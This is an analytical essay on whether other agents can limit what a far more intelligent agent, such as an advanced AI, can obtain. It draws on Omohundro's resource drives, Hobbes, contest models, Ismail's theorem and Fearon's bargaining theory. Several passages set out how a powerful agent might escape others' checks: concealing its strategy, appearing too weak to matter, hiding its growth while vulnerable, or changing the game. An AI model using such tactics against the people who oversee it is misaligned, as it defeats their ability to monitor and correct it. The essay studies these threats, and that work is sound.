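# How Other Agents Limit What a More Intelligent Agent Can Obtain

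## What it means for other agents to limit an intelligent one

An agent that chooses its actions better than everyone around it can still fail to get what it wants. Other agents may want the same things and can compete for them, guard them, threaten to retaliate or join forces. How far they can hold back a much more intelligent agent is an old question in political philosophy, and also one in AI safety, since AI systems may come to choose actions far better than any person does. Game theory, biology and the history of states are all relevant to the answer.

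An agent here is anything that chooses actions to reach its goals, such as a crow trying to get a nut, a shopkeeper, a government, or a chess program. A resource is anything scarce that helps an agent reach its goals, as computing power helps the chess program.

### Omohundro's argument that almost any goal calls for resources

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", which are tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One of these is a drive to acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on that paper, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve that goal, so it has reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter that would help, even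 though nobody gave it a goal about energy or matter. The same resources help with almost any goal, and an agent whose goal doesn't include other people's welfare has no reason of its own to spare them.

A later version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), specifies the resources the robot would seek: computing power to run its algorithms, and money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro adds that an agent that acquires a resource early can use it for longer and can keep others from using it. Where others already hold the resource, the agent has reason to take it by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Together, these steps suggest that a more intelligent agent, being better at all five methods, will end up with ever more. But Omohundro also considers the limits that other agents impose. He points out that laws and their enforcement usually keep human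 sociopaths from doing harm, and he recommends something similar for machines.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) state the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The action and the region's current state determine what happens there next and what resources the agent gets back. The agent follows the plan that leads to the final state it values most. If its resources grow from R to R′, it can still carry out every plan it could with R, because it can leave the extra unused. The best plan available with R′ is therefore at least as good as the best plan available with R. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent will trade and cooperate, but only as long as this benefits it more than taking the resources by force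 or other means.

The proof is simple and I see no fault in it, but the model has only one decision-maker. Each region responds to the agent by a fixed rule, so nobody there sees the agent's resources grow and decides to do something about it. When there are other agents, extra resources can hurt their owner, as when a full granary attracts raiders who would have ignored an empty one.

An agent that wants resources may also be unable to get them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it, and both from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would serve many of his goals, he writes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness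 and the rule of law. His example deliberately sets aside the possibility that he would not get away with it. Guards and police stop robbers who have no scruples, and such obstacles are the ones that matter for an agent with Omohundro's drives.

Other agents may even change what a more intelligent agent tries to get. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, used a formal model of choice and found that most agents with a good chance of attaining near-absolute power would be tempted to seek it, whatever their goals, unless the downsides were very large or they already expected to do very well without it. He contrasts this with a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals cannot hope for such power and seeking it is usually risky. In that world, he thinks, knowing that power is generally useful may help relatively little in predicting how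 an agent will behave.

### Hobbes on the weakest and the strongest

Chapter 13 of Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) describes people who live without a government. Hobbes grants that one person may be stronger or quicker of mind than another, but says the weakest still "has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plan or by an alliance with others who are in the same danger.

Hobbes's claim is about vulnerability, and he concludes from it that nobody can hold anything securely. A man who plants and builds on good land can expect others to arrive "with forces united" and take it, along with his life or liberty, and whoever takes it is then in the same danger. Hobbes does not say that the weak usually win, or that they end up with an equal share.

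Hobbes thought that people were even more equal in mind than in body. Prudence is only experience, he says, and equal time gives equal experience to people who apply themselves to the same things. He adds that almost everyone is content with his own share of wisdom, and that there is no greater sign of an equal distribution. The joke is a poor argument, since vanity would explain the contentment just as well. More important, he makes an exception in passing for science, the skill of reasoning from general rules, because very few people have it, "and but in few things". So his case for equal minds excludes a mental ability that he thought very unequal, and in which an AI system might be far ahead of everyone.

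The rest of Hobbes's argument has the same limit, because it begins from the premise that the differences between people are small when everything is considered together. He does not discuss an agent far outside the human range, and one passage even counts against the idea that others would limit such an agent. He writes that the reasonable course for a frightened man is to master everyone he can until he sees "no other power great enough to endanger him". That stopping point is close to what writers on AI mean by a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to defeat all rivals together before they can respond.

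### Intelligence and strength

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing intelligence with strength. Intelligence is skill at choosing actions that achieve one's goals across many situations. An intelligent general knows when to retreat, whom to trust and what to ask for in a treaty. Strength is the ability to win a contest, which depends partly on intelligence but also on numbers, weapons, position and resources already held. A general with poor judgement may therefore be stronger than a more intelligent one if he has three times the troops.

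The definition of intelligence needs to refer to skill in choosing. If the word meant success in getting what one wants, the more intelligent agent would get more by definition, and no experiment or war could count as evidence for or against that claim.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use chess to explain why someone might expect intelligence to be enough. A person playing against a far better chess program cannot predict its next move, but can predict with great confidence that it will win. This prediction is reliable because the rules of chess make the outcome depend almost entirely on the choice of moves, since both sides start with the same pieces and no third player may join. If the better player starts without a queen, the outcome is harder to predict, because it depends on whether the gap in skill is large enough to make up for the missing piece.

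In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes makes a similar distinction. He counts bodily strength, prudence and eloquence as natural powers. Riches, reputation and friends are instrumental powers, which people acquire through their natural powers or by luck and then use to acquire more. He also treats strength as relative. In chapter 17, he says that how many people must band together to be secure depends on how they compare with the enemy they fear, so no particular number is always enough.

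I think the main disagreement is about these instrumental powers. An agent might have a superb mind but no money, weapons or friends. Someone who expects others to limit it will say that it has to get all these things from them, that this takes time, and that they may notice and refuse. Someone who expects no such limit will answer that intelligence is useful for getting exactly these things, and that a clever enough agent will do so quickly and without attracting attention. The two may agree completely about how intelligent the agent is but disagree about how well it can use that intelligence to gain other kinds of power.

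### Three ways to limit an agent

Suppose a brilliant newcomer opens a taxi firm in a town with several established ones. Passengers take 200,000 rides a year and always choose the cheapest firm. The established firms spend £9 on each ride and charge £12. The newcomer plans her routes so well that a ride costs her £8. If the others kept charging £12, she could charge £11.99, take every passenger and make £798,000 a year.

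Her rivals will probably not keep charging £12. If they cut their fare to £9, she will lose her passengers by charging more, so the best she can do is charge £8.99 and make £198,000. Their fare limits what she can earn with any pricing strategy, so being even better at choosing fares would not help her. These fares are also an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. She would lose passengers by raising her fare, and her rivals could win passengers back only by charging less than a ride costs them.

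The established firms can also make it more expensive for her to win passengers by advertising, paying their drivers to stay and objecting to her licence. If she has to spend £150,000 a year responding, she still gets the passengers but keeps only £48,000.

They can also deter her by making the attempt not worthwhile. Suppose they announce that if she enters the market, they will charge £7 a ride for a year, which would cost her £300,000. If she thinks there is an even chance they will do it, she expects to lose £51,000 (half of £300,000 minus half of the £198,000 she would otherwise gain), so she stays out. But she may not believe them, since they would lose £2 on every ride at that fare.

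An agent that has a probability p of winning a prize worth V, and must give up something worth c to try for it, can expect to gain pV − c. A cap limits V. Opposition raises c and may also lower p. A threat subtracts a further expected loss, and deters the agent if the result is less than it would get by not trying.

The town also shows why it matters what the agents are competing for. In a constant-sum game, whatever one agent gains the others lose. The contest for rides is such a game because the total is fixed at 200,000, but the contest for profit is not, because a fare war can leave every firm poorer. Sometimes agents hardly limit each other. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would each give way if another suggested something different. Each can get any pizza he chooses, and none has less power because the others have it too. Once people want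 different things and refuse to give way, he thinks, power must be at least partly rivalrous, because one person can secure an outcome only if the others cannot prevent it.

More intelligence might help the newcomer find a way to run a car for £7, and every penny she saves raises the cap. It might also help her work out which of her rivals' advertisements she can ignore. It could make her more willing to defy a threat, by showing her that the others are bluffing, or less willing, by keeping her out of a fare war that a more foolish entrepreneur would have blundered into. She might also buy her rivals or invent something that makes taxis obsolete, but the figures above all assume that she plays the game as she finds it. The view that a large enough lead in intelligence removes these limits is most plausible where the agent can change the game.

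### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem holds for agents of any intelligence, as long as its assumptions hold, and no other kind of evidence is that general. But the proof cannot show that a real contest fits those assumptions, and much remains to be shown when the model has only one decision-maker, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's does.

Experiments are better for showing causes, because researchers can change one thing, such as the number of rivals, and keep the rest the same. But the subjects have to be animals, people or AI systems that already exist, and the stakes are often small. The differences in intelligence among them may be nothing like the difference between a person and a much more capable AI system.

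Historical contests have real stakes and can last for decades. But nobody assigned the strong and weak sides at random, and a clever loser may have lost for several reasons at once. Deterrence is especially hard to find in the historical record. If a threat keeps the taxi entrepreneur out of the market, there is no fare war or bankrupt firm for a historian to count, so a tally of open contests will miss the cases in which a threat worked best.

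Any conclusion about an agent far more intelligent than every living person has to rely partly on analogy, and an analogy is reliable only if the two cases share the feature that the argument depends on. Hobbes's argument applies to such an agent only if people could still destroy it by a secret plan or by joining together. As evidence, Hobbes pointed out that people arm themselves for a journey, lock their doors at night and lock their chests even at home. This is good evidence of how much people fear one another, but it doesn't show how much a far more intelligent agent would have to fear from them.

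## Theory of contests between two unequal agents

### The minimax value

In rock-paper-scissors, two players show a hand at the same moment, and rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock. Suppose the loser of each round pays the winner £1. A child secretly rolls a die before each round and plays rock on a 1 or 2, paper on a 3 or 4 and scissors on a 5 or 6. On average he will win a third of the rounds, lose a third and tie a third, whatever the other player does. A far more intelligent opponent could study him for a year and still gain nothing on average, because nothing it learned would help it predict the next roll.

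Game theorists call this figure the minimax value. It is the lowest average payoff one player can hold the other to, however well the other plays. In 1928, John von Neumann proved that in any two-player constant-sum game with a finite number of strategies, it is also the highest average payoff the other player can guarantee. The value depends only on the rules and the starting position, which may favour one side. If one player collected £2 for each win and paid only £1 for each loss, her value would be about 33p a round, and neither player's intelligence would affect it.

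This cap protects only an opponent who can find the right strategy and stick to it, so it protects the weaker player less as games get more complicated. In rock-paper-scissors, a child can play the right strategy by rolling a die. In draughts, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. A person who played perfectly would therefore at least draw against any machine, but nobody can remember enough positions to do it. Nobody knows a perfect strategy for chess, so its minimax value doesn't help a person who is losing to a chess engine.

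Stavrianos, mentored by the AI researcher Alex Turner, worked out a more general version in 2021. He defines a player's power as the highest average payoff it could get by choosing its own strategy while the other players keep theirs. If a player might have any of several goals, its power is the average over those goals. His theorem is that in a constant-sum game with total payoff c, the players' powers add up to at least c, and to exactly c only when their strategies form an equilibrium.

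A player's power, meaning its best available payoff, is at least the payoff it actually gets. The actual payoffs add up to c, so the powers add up to at least c. If the powers add up to exactly c, every player is already getting its best available payoff, so their strategies form an equilibrium.

Stavrianos gives the example of two beginners at chess. Both have the power to win, because either could beat the other by playing perfectly. Only one of them can win, but if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, their powers add up to 2, and the extra 1 comes entirely from their mistakes.

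On this definition, a player's power depends only on what the others do, so an agent doesn't raise its own power by becoming more intelligent. It uses more of the power it already has and, as Stavrianos points out, lowers the power of the others by giving them fewer mistakes to exploit. With only two players, if one plays its minimax strategy, the other can't get more than its own value, so an agent can exceed that value only when its opponent makes mistakes.

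The theorem nearly restates the definition of an equilibrium, and it doesn't show how large the mistakes will be. It is consistent with an agent taking almost everything when its opponent plays badly at everything. The theorem also depends on the players' interests being opposed. Stavrianos suspects that if all players had identical rewards, each would keep the power it has in its best case. Turner's website now carries a warning that a reward function does not specify what a trained AI system pursues. This doesn't affect the proof, because its payoffs can represent whatever an agent pursues.

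### What opposition costs the stronger side

In the games so far, players spend nothing to play. In a contest, each side spends resources to raise its chance of winning a prize, and usually neither gets them back. The survey *The theory of contests* describes a contest model as having contenders, the effort each may choose, a prize, and a contest success function, which turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning.

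Suppose the town with the taxi firms decides to give one firm the sole right to serve the airport, which is worth V = £1 million. The newcomer spends x on lobbying and her one rival spends y. Her chance of winning is

p = ax/(ax + y)

where a is how much more effective her spending is. If a = 1, her chance is simply her share of the total. If a = 4, each pound she spends persuades the council as much as four of her rival's.

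She can expect to gain Vax/(ax + y) − x, and her rival can expect Vy/(ax + y) − y. Each keeps spending until one more pound would add only one pound to expected winnings. Differentiating the two expressions gives

aVy/(ax + y)² = 1 for the newcomer, and aVx/(ax + y)² = 1 for the rival.

These equations differ only in whether the numerator contains y or x, so x = y. The two firms spend the same amount, even though the newcomer's spending is far more effective. Substituting y = x into either equation gives x = aV/(a + 1)². The newcomer wins with probability a/(a + 1) and nets a²V/(a + 1)², while her rival nets V/(a + 1)².

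| a | Each side spends | Stronger side wins | Stronger side nets | Weaker side nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25V | 50% | 0.25V | 0.25V |
| 2 | 0.22V | 67% | 0.44V | 0.11V |
| 4 | 0.16V | 80% | 0.64V | 0.04V |
| 9 | 0.09V | 90% | 0.81V | 0.01V |
| 99 | 0.01V | 99% | 0.98V | 0.0001V |

With a = 4, each firm spends £160,000. The newcomer wins 80% of the time and nets £640,000 on average, while her rival nets £40,000. Opposition costs her an average of £360,000, with £200,000 coming from the chance of losing and £160,000 from lobbying. The firms could save £320,000 between them by settling, if they could agree on terms. With a = 99, opposition costs her only about £20,000. In this model, a single rival is a serious obstacle to a somewhat stronger agent but becomes a trivial one when the agent's advantage is enormous.

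Adding more rivals changes this less than one might expect. Suppose four firms oppose the newcomer, each lobbying for itself and each as weak as the first. The same method gives her about a 76% chance of winning and a net gain of about £585,000. Each of the four spends about £55,000, wins 6% of the time and nets about £3,500. They have so little effect because they also compete with each other, so each new rival leads the others to spend less. Even with an unlimited number of separate rivals, she would win 75% of the time and net £562,500. Rivals who coordinated might do better, for example by sharing what they learned about the council so that each pound had more effect.

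The formula also gives the weaker side some chance however little it spends. In some other contests, the side with the higher effective effort always wins. The newcomer's rival would never spend more than £1 million in such a contest, because the prize is worth no more than that. The newcomer can match that effort for £250,000, so she can secure at least £750,000. In equilibrium she nets exactly £750,000 and her rival nets nothing.

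Neither side can spend a predictable amount, because the other would either slightly outspend it or spend nothing, so both randomise. The rival stays out three-quarters of the time, and the newcomer wins 87.5% of the time. Comparing the two formulas shows that the stronger side nets more from the unforgiving contest when a is above about 1.6. Below that, the two sides are so evenly matched that they waste most of the prize's value trying to outbid each other.

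All these figures assume the newcomer can spend as much as she wants. If she has only £20,000, her rival's best reply is to spend about £203,000, and her chance of winning falls to 28%, even though she is still four times better at lobbying.

### Hirshleifer's paradox of power

The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in *The Paradox of Power* (1991) that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have reason to put a larger share of what they have into fighting. He used this to explain why politics often redistributes income from rich to poor.

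In a simple example, two villages share a valley, one with 70 adults and the other with 30. Each adult either farms, growing one tonne of grain, or fights. After the harvest, the villages divide all the grain in proportion to their numbers of fighters. Moving one person from farming to fighting reduces the harvest by one tonne, whichever village does it, and when the militias are the same size, an extra fighter raises either village's share by the same amount. So in equilibrium both villages send 25 people to fight, which is 36% of the larger village's adults and 83% of the smaller one's. The remaining 50 people grow 50 tonnes, and each village gets 25.

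The larger village began with more than twice as many people as the smaller one, but both ended with the same amount of grain. If the smaller village had only 20 adults and the larger one 80, they could not end up equal. The smaller village would send everyone to fight and still have fewer fighters than it wanted. Even then, the larger village would get only 1.24 times as much grain with four times as many adults.

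Hirshleifer found that the richer side gets further ahead only when conflict is decisive enough, meaning a small lead in fighting effort brings a large lead in what a side receives. Suppose each village's share of the valley's harvest is proportional to the fifth power of its number of fighters. The village of 30 sends everyone to fight, the village of 70 sends about 38, and the larger village takes 76% of a harvest of only 32 tonnes. The larger village started with 2.3 times as many people as its neighbour and ends with 3.2 times as much grain.

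The paradox is about wealth, so a more intelligent agent may not lose its advantage in the same way. Intelligence might make the agent better at fighting, at producing, or at both, and these abilities have very different effects.

### Why a more productive agent may have less power

Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights*, studied two agents who choose between producing and coercing where no law protects what they make. He found that, other things being equal, an agent has less power the more valuable its resources are in production, because it gives up more output when it arms. For example, an excellent farmer loses more grain than a poor one by spending an hour on guard duty, so the excellent farmer does less of it.

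The valley can illustrate this too, with 50 adults in each of its two villages, Upper and Lower. Upper is f times as good as Lower at fighting and g times as good at farming. Each village adds fighters until one more would lose it as much grain from farming as he would win by fighting. Upper's share of the harvest divided by Lower's then equals the square root of f/g.

| Upper's advantage | Upper's fighters | Lower's fighters | Upper's grain (tonnes) | Lower's grain (tonnes) |
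|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Twice as good at fighting | 21 | 29 | 29.3 | 20.7 |
| Twice as good at farming | 22 | 31 | 31.1 | 43.9 |
| Twice as good at both | 19 | 38 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

When Upper doubles its skill at farming, it has more grain, but most of the extra goes to Lower. When Upper doubles its skill at everything, it ends up no richer than Lower. Lower has so little to gain from farming by comparison that it puts three-quarters of its people into the militia. An agent that is better at everything by the same factor therefore gets no larger share than the other agent, and one whose intelligence mainly helps it produce may even end up with less.

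These results depend heavily on the assumption that everything either side produces can be seized. If Upper can hide half its grain, the rule no longer holds. The advantage also depends on who is fighting whom. *The paradox of power revisited* (Cruz and Torrens, 2019) models people who fight over shares within a group and also cooperate against other groups. Within the group, the less productive had the advantage because they gave up less output by arming, but between groups the more productive side had the advantage because it could mobilise resources more easily. A highly productive AI system might be in either kind of contest.

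Skaperdas also found that two agents may cooperate even if they will never meet again, and that one may dominate the other while they cooperate. The absence of fighting therefore does not show that the two agents are equally powerful.

### Ismail's Superhuman Machine

Mehmet Ismail, an economist at King's College London, seems to have found a much stronger limit. Ismail (2022), in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, models a person and a machine who play two-player games. Both can see every earlier move, and in some of the games both can gain. He makes four assumptions:

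- Superhuman Machine: the machine outperforms the person in at least one game, and the person outperforms the machine in none. In every game there is also some way for the person to play that gives the machine at least the average payoff of human players.
- Access to Machine's Strategy: at every point in every game, the person can take the machine's strategy as given, much as a chess player might consult an engine during a match.
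- Rationality: the person chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff against the machine's.
- Strategic Unpredictability: the person is always free to choose a strategy other than the one the machine predicts.

One player outperforms the other if it has a higher expected payoff over a series of games in which the two swap roles. Ismail proved that the four assumptions cannot all be true together, although any three of them can.

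His proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. On the first turn, the first player can stop and take £2, leaving £1 for the second player. If she continues, the second player can stop and take £4, leaving her £1. On the third turn, the first player can take £4 and leave £3, and on the fourth, the second player can take £6 and leave £3. The pot keeps growing in the same way. In a game of twelve turns, the second player can stop on the last turn and take £14, leaving £11. If he continues instead, he gets £13 and the first player gets £14.

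He would stop there. Knowing this, she would stop one turn earlier, he would stop before that, and so on back to the first move, where she takes £2. Real people rarely do this. Ismail cites a review of experiments by Krockow, Colman and Pulford, in which people playing games of this type got on average at least 40% of the way through before someone stopped. A machine that always stopped at once would earn less than people do, so a superhuman machine has to continue at least some of the time. But a person who knows when the machine plans to stop can stop just before it, take the larger amount and outperform it.

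The November 2023 version of the proof has two weaknesses. Ismail puts average human earnings above 0.8m − 0.5 in a game of m turns, but he seems to have counted each player's turns as if they were the turns of both. His own payoffs give about 0.4m + 0.5. The mistake does little harm, since the argument still works for games of at least twelve turns, rather than at least six.

The other weakness is more serious because it affects what a rational person would do. Ismail claims that a person who plays the best reply will always end up ahead. Suppose that in the twelve-turn game the machine continues on its first four turns, stops on its fifth with a probability of 60%, and always stops on its sixth. The person knows this strategy but not how the random choice will come out. Her best reply is to let the machine reach its fifth turn and, if it continues, to stop on her next turn. Over the two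 roles this earns her £20.40 on average, while the machine earns £21.20. If she stopped a turn earlier, she would finish ahead, with £20 against £16, but she would earn 40p less. Ismail's theorem still holds, because his formal definition requires only that some strategy would put her ahead, but a person who wants as much money as possible would choose the strategy that leaves her behind the machine.

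The theorem depends mainly on the person seeing the machine's strategy before she chooses her own, while the machine has to act without knowing hers. Ismail shows that without this access she would be guessing, and the machine could be superhuman after all. He recommends giving selected researchers access to research on superhuman machines. But an agent trying to win would have a strong reason to conceal its plans, and access helps less against an agent that randomises. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, knowing that an opponent will choose by rolling a die gives a player no advantage.

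The assumption that the person is unpredictable could also fail against a much more intelligent agent. *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022), the first version of the paper, called this assumption "Freedom of the Mind" and ruled out a digital copy of the person's brain that would let the machine predict her decisions. An agent might predict people well enough without such a copy.

Even if all of Ismail's assumptions about the person hold, the theorem shows very little about how many resources the machine can obtain, because it compares the machine's payoff with the person's. A machine that leaves a centipede game with £9 while the person takes £12 still gets much more than the £2 it would have had by stopping at the start.

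### Surprise, new weapons and changes to the game

In the contest for the airport, both firms know that the contest is happening and how effective the newcomer is. Hiding her ability would not necessarily help her, because here a reputation for skill discourages opposition. If her rival mistakenly thinks they are equals, it will spend £250,000 instead of £160,000, and the most she can net falls from £640,000 to £562,500.

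It's different if she can seem too weak to matter. Suppose her rival believes that her lobbying is a hundred times less effective than its own. The rival will spend less than £10,000, and by spending £47,000 she can win 95% of the time and net about £903,000 on average. If the rival doesn't notice the contest and spends nothing, she can win with £1. An agent that can choose when others find out about a contest may therefore avoid most of the cost of opposition without becoming any stronger.

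The models also treat a as fixed, although an intelligent agent might raise it by inventing something. Going from a = 4 to a = 99 is worth about £340,000 to the newcomer in this one contest, and far more if the invention also works in other contests. The equations give the value of an advantage, but not how quickly intelligence produces one or how long others take to copy it.

Early advantages may also grow. Papazyan (2025), in *Power Consolidation in Groups*, models agents who accumulate power over time. If they start out closely matched, they have similar reasons to build power and do so at similar rates. If one outmatches the rest, it accumulates power faster, and the others can't catch up because their costs rise too steeply when they try to speed up. So a contest that looks harmless when played once might give one agent a lasting lead.

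Finally, each of these results applies to a particular game, and a clever enough agent may find a way to play a different one. Rolling a die protects the child at rock-paper-scissors only because both players show their hands at the same moment. An opponent with quick enough eyes could see the child's fingers begin to open and choose its own hand a few hundredths of a second later. It would win every round, though the game would look the same to anyone watching. The child could restore the original game by having both players write down their choices first, but he would need to work out why he was losing before he ran out of money.

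## Theory of deterrence and bargaining

The two firms lobbying for the airport spent £320,000 between them on a prize they could have shared for nothing. Wars are puzzling for the same reason. Both governments know beforehand that fighting will kill people and cost money, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to war. To reach it, the stronger side may have to accept less than it could seize.

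### Fearon's bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) identifies the settlements that two states would both prefer to war. In its model, the states dispute something they can divide, such as territory. If they fight, state A wins everything with probability p, and otherwise state B does. Whoever wins, fighting causes losses of c<sub>A</sub> to A and c<sub>B</sub> to B. If the whole prize is worth 1, war is worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B. Both therefore prefer peace whenever A's share is above p − c<sub>A</sub> and below p + c<sub>B</sub>. Fearon calls these shares the bargaining range.

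Suppose a large country and a small one both claim an island worth £100 million. The large country would win a war with probability 0.8, and the war would cost each side £15 million. Fighting is then worth 80 − 15 = £65 million to the large country and 20 − 15 = £5 million to the small one. Any division that gives the large country between £65 million and £95 million is better for both than war. The range is £30 million wide because the war would cost the two countries that much in total.

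Skill at bargaining affects only where in this range they settle. Fearon shows that if one side can make a final offer and knows everything about the other, it will offer terms that the other only just prefers to war. The large country would get £95 million if it made the final offer and £65 million if the small country did. Even a superb negotiator could not get the large country £96 million without deceiving the small country about its chances in a war, because the small country would do better by fighting.

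The two sides also need some way to divide the prize. An island with a single harbour may be hard to split, but they could share its income or draw lots for it, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) points out that a lottery can give each side the same chance of winning as a war would, without the losses from fighting. But the loser may refuse to hand over the island.

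Fearon also assumes that neither side likes to gamble. Suppose the large country's government wants the whole island so badly that a 70% share is worth only £50 million to it. Then it would rather fight, because the expected value of fighting is £65 million. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had such preferences, since leaders who did would keep gambling until they lost their states, though he thinks Hitler may have been an exception. But an agent that is very good at achieving its goals can still have goals that make all-or-nothing gambles attractive.

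### When a threat is enough

An agent that could win a prize V with probability p, at a cost c, should attack only if

pV − c > s

where s is what it already gets from peace. Suppose the large country already gets £70 million from the island. The table gives the value of war to it for different chances of winning and different costs.

| Chance of winning | Cost of fighting | Value of war | Better than £70 million? |
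|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | £15 million | £65 million | No |
| 0.95 | £15 million | £80 million | Yes |
| 0.95 | £30 million | £65 million | No |
| 1 | £35 million | £65 million | No |

The cost of fighting deters the large country only when its chance of winning is below 0.85, so it is deterred at 0.8 but not at 0.95.

When deterrence fails in this way, there may still be no war. With only a 5% chance of winning, the small country would expect fighting to gain it £5 million and cost it £15 million, so it would do better to give up the whole island. Powell shows that in the basic model, a side that knows how much its opponent requires will prefer to concede that amount, however large, because conceding avoids the cost of fighting. A small country that cares about its reputation may still resist. Fearon suggests that Finland and the Chechens may have had reason to fight losing wars against a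 much larger opponent to show that they were hard to subjugate.

The last two rows of the table show that the small country can deter an attack without improving its chance of winning, as long as it can do enough damage. Even an agent that is certain to win has reason not to attack if victory would cost it more than £30 million. Nuclear deterrence relies on the same principle.

The damage needed to deter an attack depends on the stakes. If the island were worth £200 million and the large country still had 70% of it, peace would be worth £140 million to that country. War at the original odds, with the same £15 million in losses, would be worth £145 million, so those losses would no longer deter it.

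Keeping the peace can also be expensive. If the large country has to spend £8 million on patrols to protect its share, peace leaves it with £62 million. It would then prefer a war worth £65 million that ended the threat for good. Powell argues that states may fight for this reason even when neither has any secrets from the other.

### Hidden costs and hidden strength

So far, both countries have known how much the other would lose by fighting. Suppose instead that a war would cost the small country either £15 million or, if its people are readier to make sacrifices, only £5 million. It will accept £5 million of the island's value if its costs are high, but will insist on £15 million if they are low. The large country can demand £85 million and be sure to get it, or demand £95 million and risk a war that is worth £65 million to it. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the small country's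 costs are high, the bigger demand is worth 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 65 = £89 million on average. This is more than the certain £85 million, so the large country does better on average by accepting a one-in-five chance of a war that both sides would rather avoid.

Asking the small country how much it would lose in a war wouldn't help, because it would say its losses would be small whether or not that was true. Fearon proved that in a game like this one, as long as the side making the demand doesn't choose it at random, statements a side can make without losing anything change neither the demand nor the risk of war. Mobilising troops can be more convincing, because a less determined state would hesitate to do it. But it is convincing partly because it could start a war.

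Secrets about strength are harder to deal with than secrets about costs. If both sides know that one has a 0.8 chance of winning and the other 0.2, a mediator can propose dividing the island in the same proportion. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) explains that each side will prefer this division to war, whatever its costs of fighting. But if a side's strength is secret, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side will fight unless it gets a larger share. If it could get this share just by claiming to be strong, a weak side would make the same claim, so the larger share has to come with some risk of war to discourage bluffing. Other agents would have the same difficulty with anyone whose abilities they couldn't measure.

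Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Its government would have accepted a compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but it couldn't use its superior knowledge to get one. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan couldn't prove its case without giving away its plan of attack.

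Secrets may explain fewer wars than this suggests. If governments reasoned as the model assumes, an opponent's refusal to back down would sometimes make them lower their own estimate of their chances of winning. Fearon knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis. He suggested that governments may disagree about their relative strength more because their ability to reason is limited than because military capabilities are secret. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

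### Why growing stronger can invite attack

Two sides with no secrets may still fight if one of them will later have reason to break a deal. Suppose a rising country would have a 50% chance of winning a war with its neighbour over the island today, but a 90% chance tomorrow. As before, the island is worth £100 million and a war costs each side £15 million.

The neighbour can expect 50 − 15 = £35 million by attacking today. Tomorrow the rising country could expect 90 − 15 = £75 million by fighting, so it won't settle for less, which leaves the neighbour at most £25 million. If we ignore what either side consumes in the meantime, the neighbour does better to attack now.

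War today is worth only £35 million to the rising country too. Both countries would be better off if the rising country could promise its neighbour £40 million and keep £60 million. But tomorrow it will have no reason to accept £60 million when it can get at least £75 million, and the neighbour knows this. The promise would work if a court or a stronger state could enforce it.

Fearon stresses that the rising country's neighbour attacks because of the peace it would have to accept later. The neighbour doesn't have to expect an invasion, and the rising country doesn't have to be hostile. Growing capability can therefore provoke an attack even when all sides understand each other's intentions perfectly.

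Powell found that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. Here the chance of winning shifts by 40 percentage points, which is worth £40 million, and peace saves only £30 million. If the rising country's chance rose to only 0.75, its neighbour could still get as much as £40 million tomorrow, and they might avoid a war.

A slower rise also leaves more time for compensation. The rising country could let its neighbour have all the island's income until the odds changed. This would be just enough to keep the peace if that income were a ninth of the island's total value and the neighbour also got the best possible terms afterwards. If the neighbour expected the worst possible terms afterwards, it would need 35% of the total value in advance.

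Debs (2024) points out in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* that the weaker a rising state is at the start, the more attractive it is to attack. If the rising country's chance of winning today were 0.2 instead of 0.5, its neighbour could expect £65 million from attacking at once. An agent that will one day be very powerful is therefore in most danger while it is still weak, provided others can foresee its growth. This gives it a strong reason to hide that growth, because a neighbour that expected the odds to stay even would accept any lasting settlement worth more than £35 million to it.

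The rising country could also give up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make gains too, which reduced the rivals' temptation to attack. But the rising country has to give up something it can't easily take back, because a promise not to use a weapon has the same weakness as a promise not to demand more of the island.

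Conceding resources to an opponent can itself shift power toward that opponent. Baliga and Sjöström call this "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave him in peace. Each payment can make the next demand harder to refuse, so the payer may prefer to fight at the start. They add that a series of small payments may still be better than war if power increases gradually with wealth and the recipient can keep its promises for a short time.

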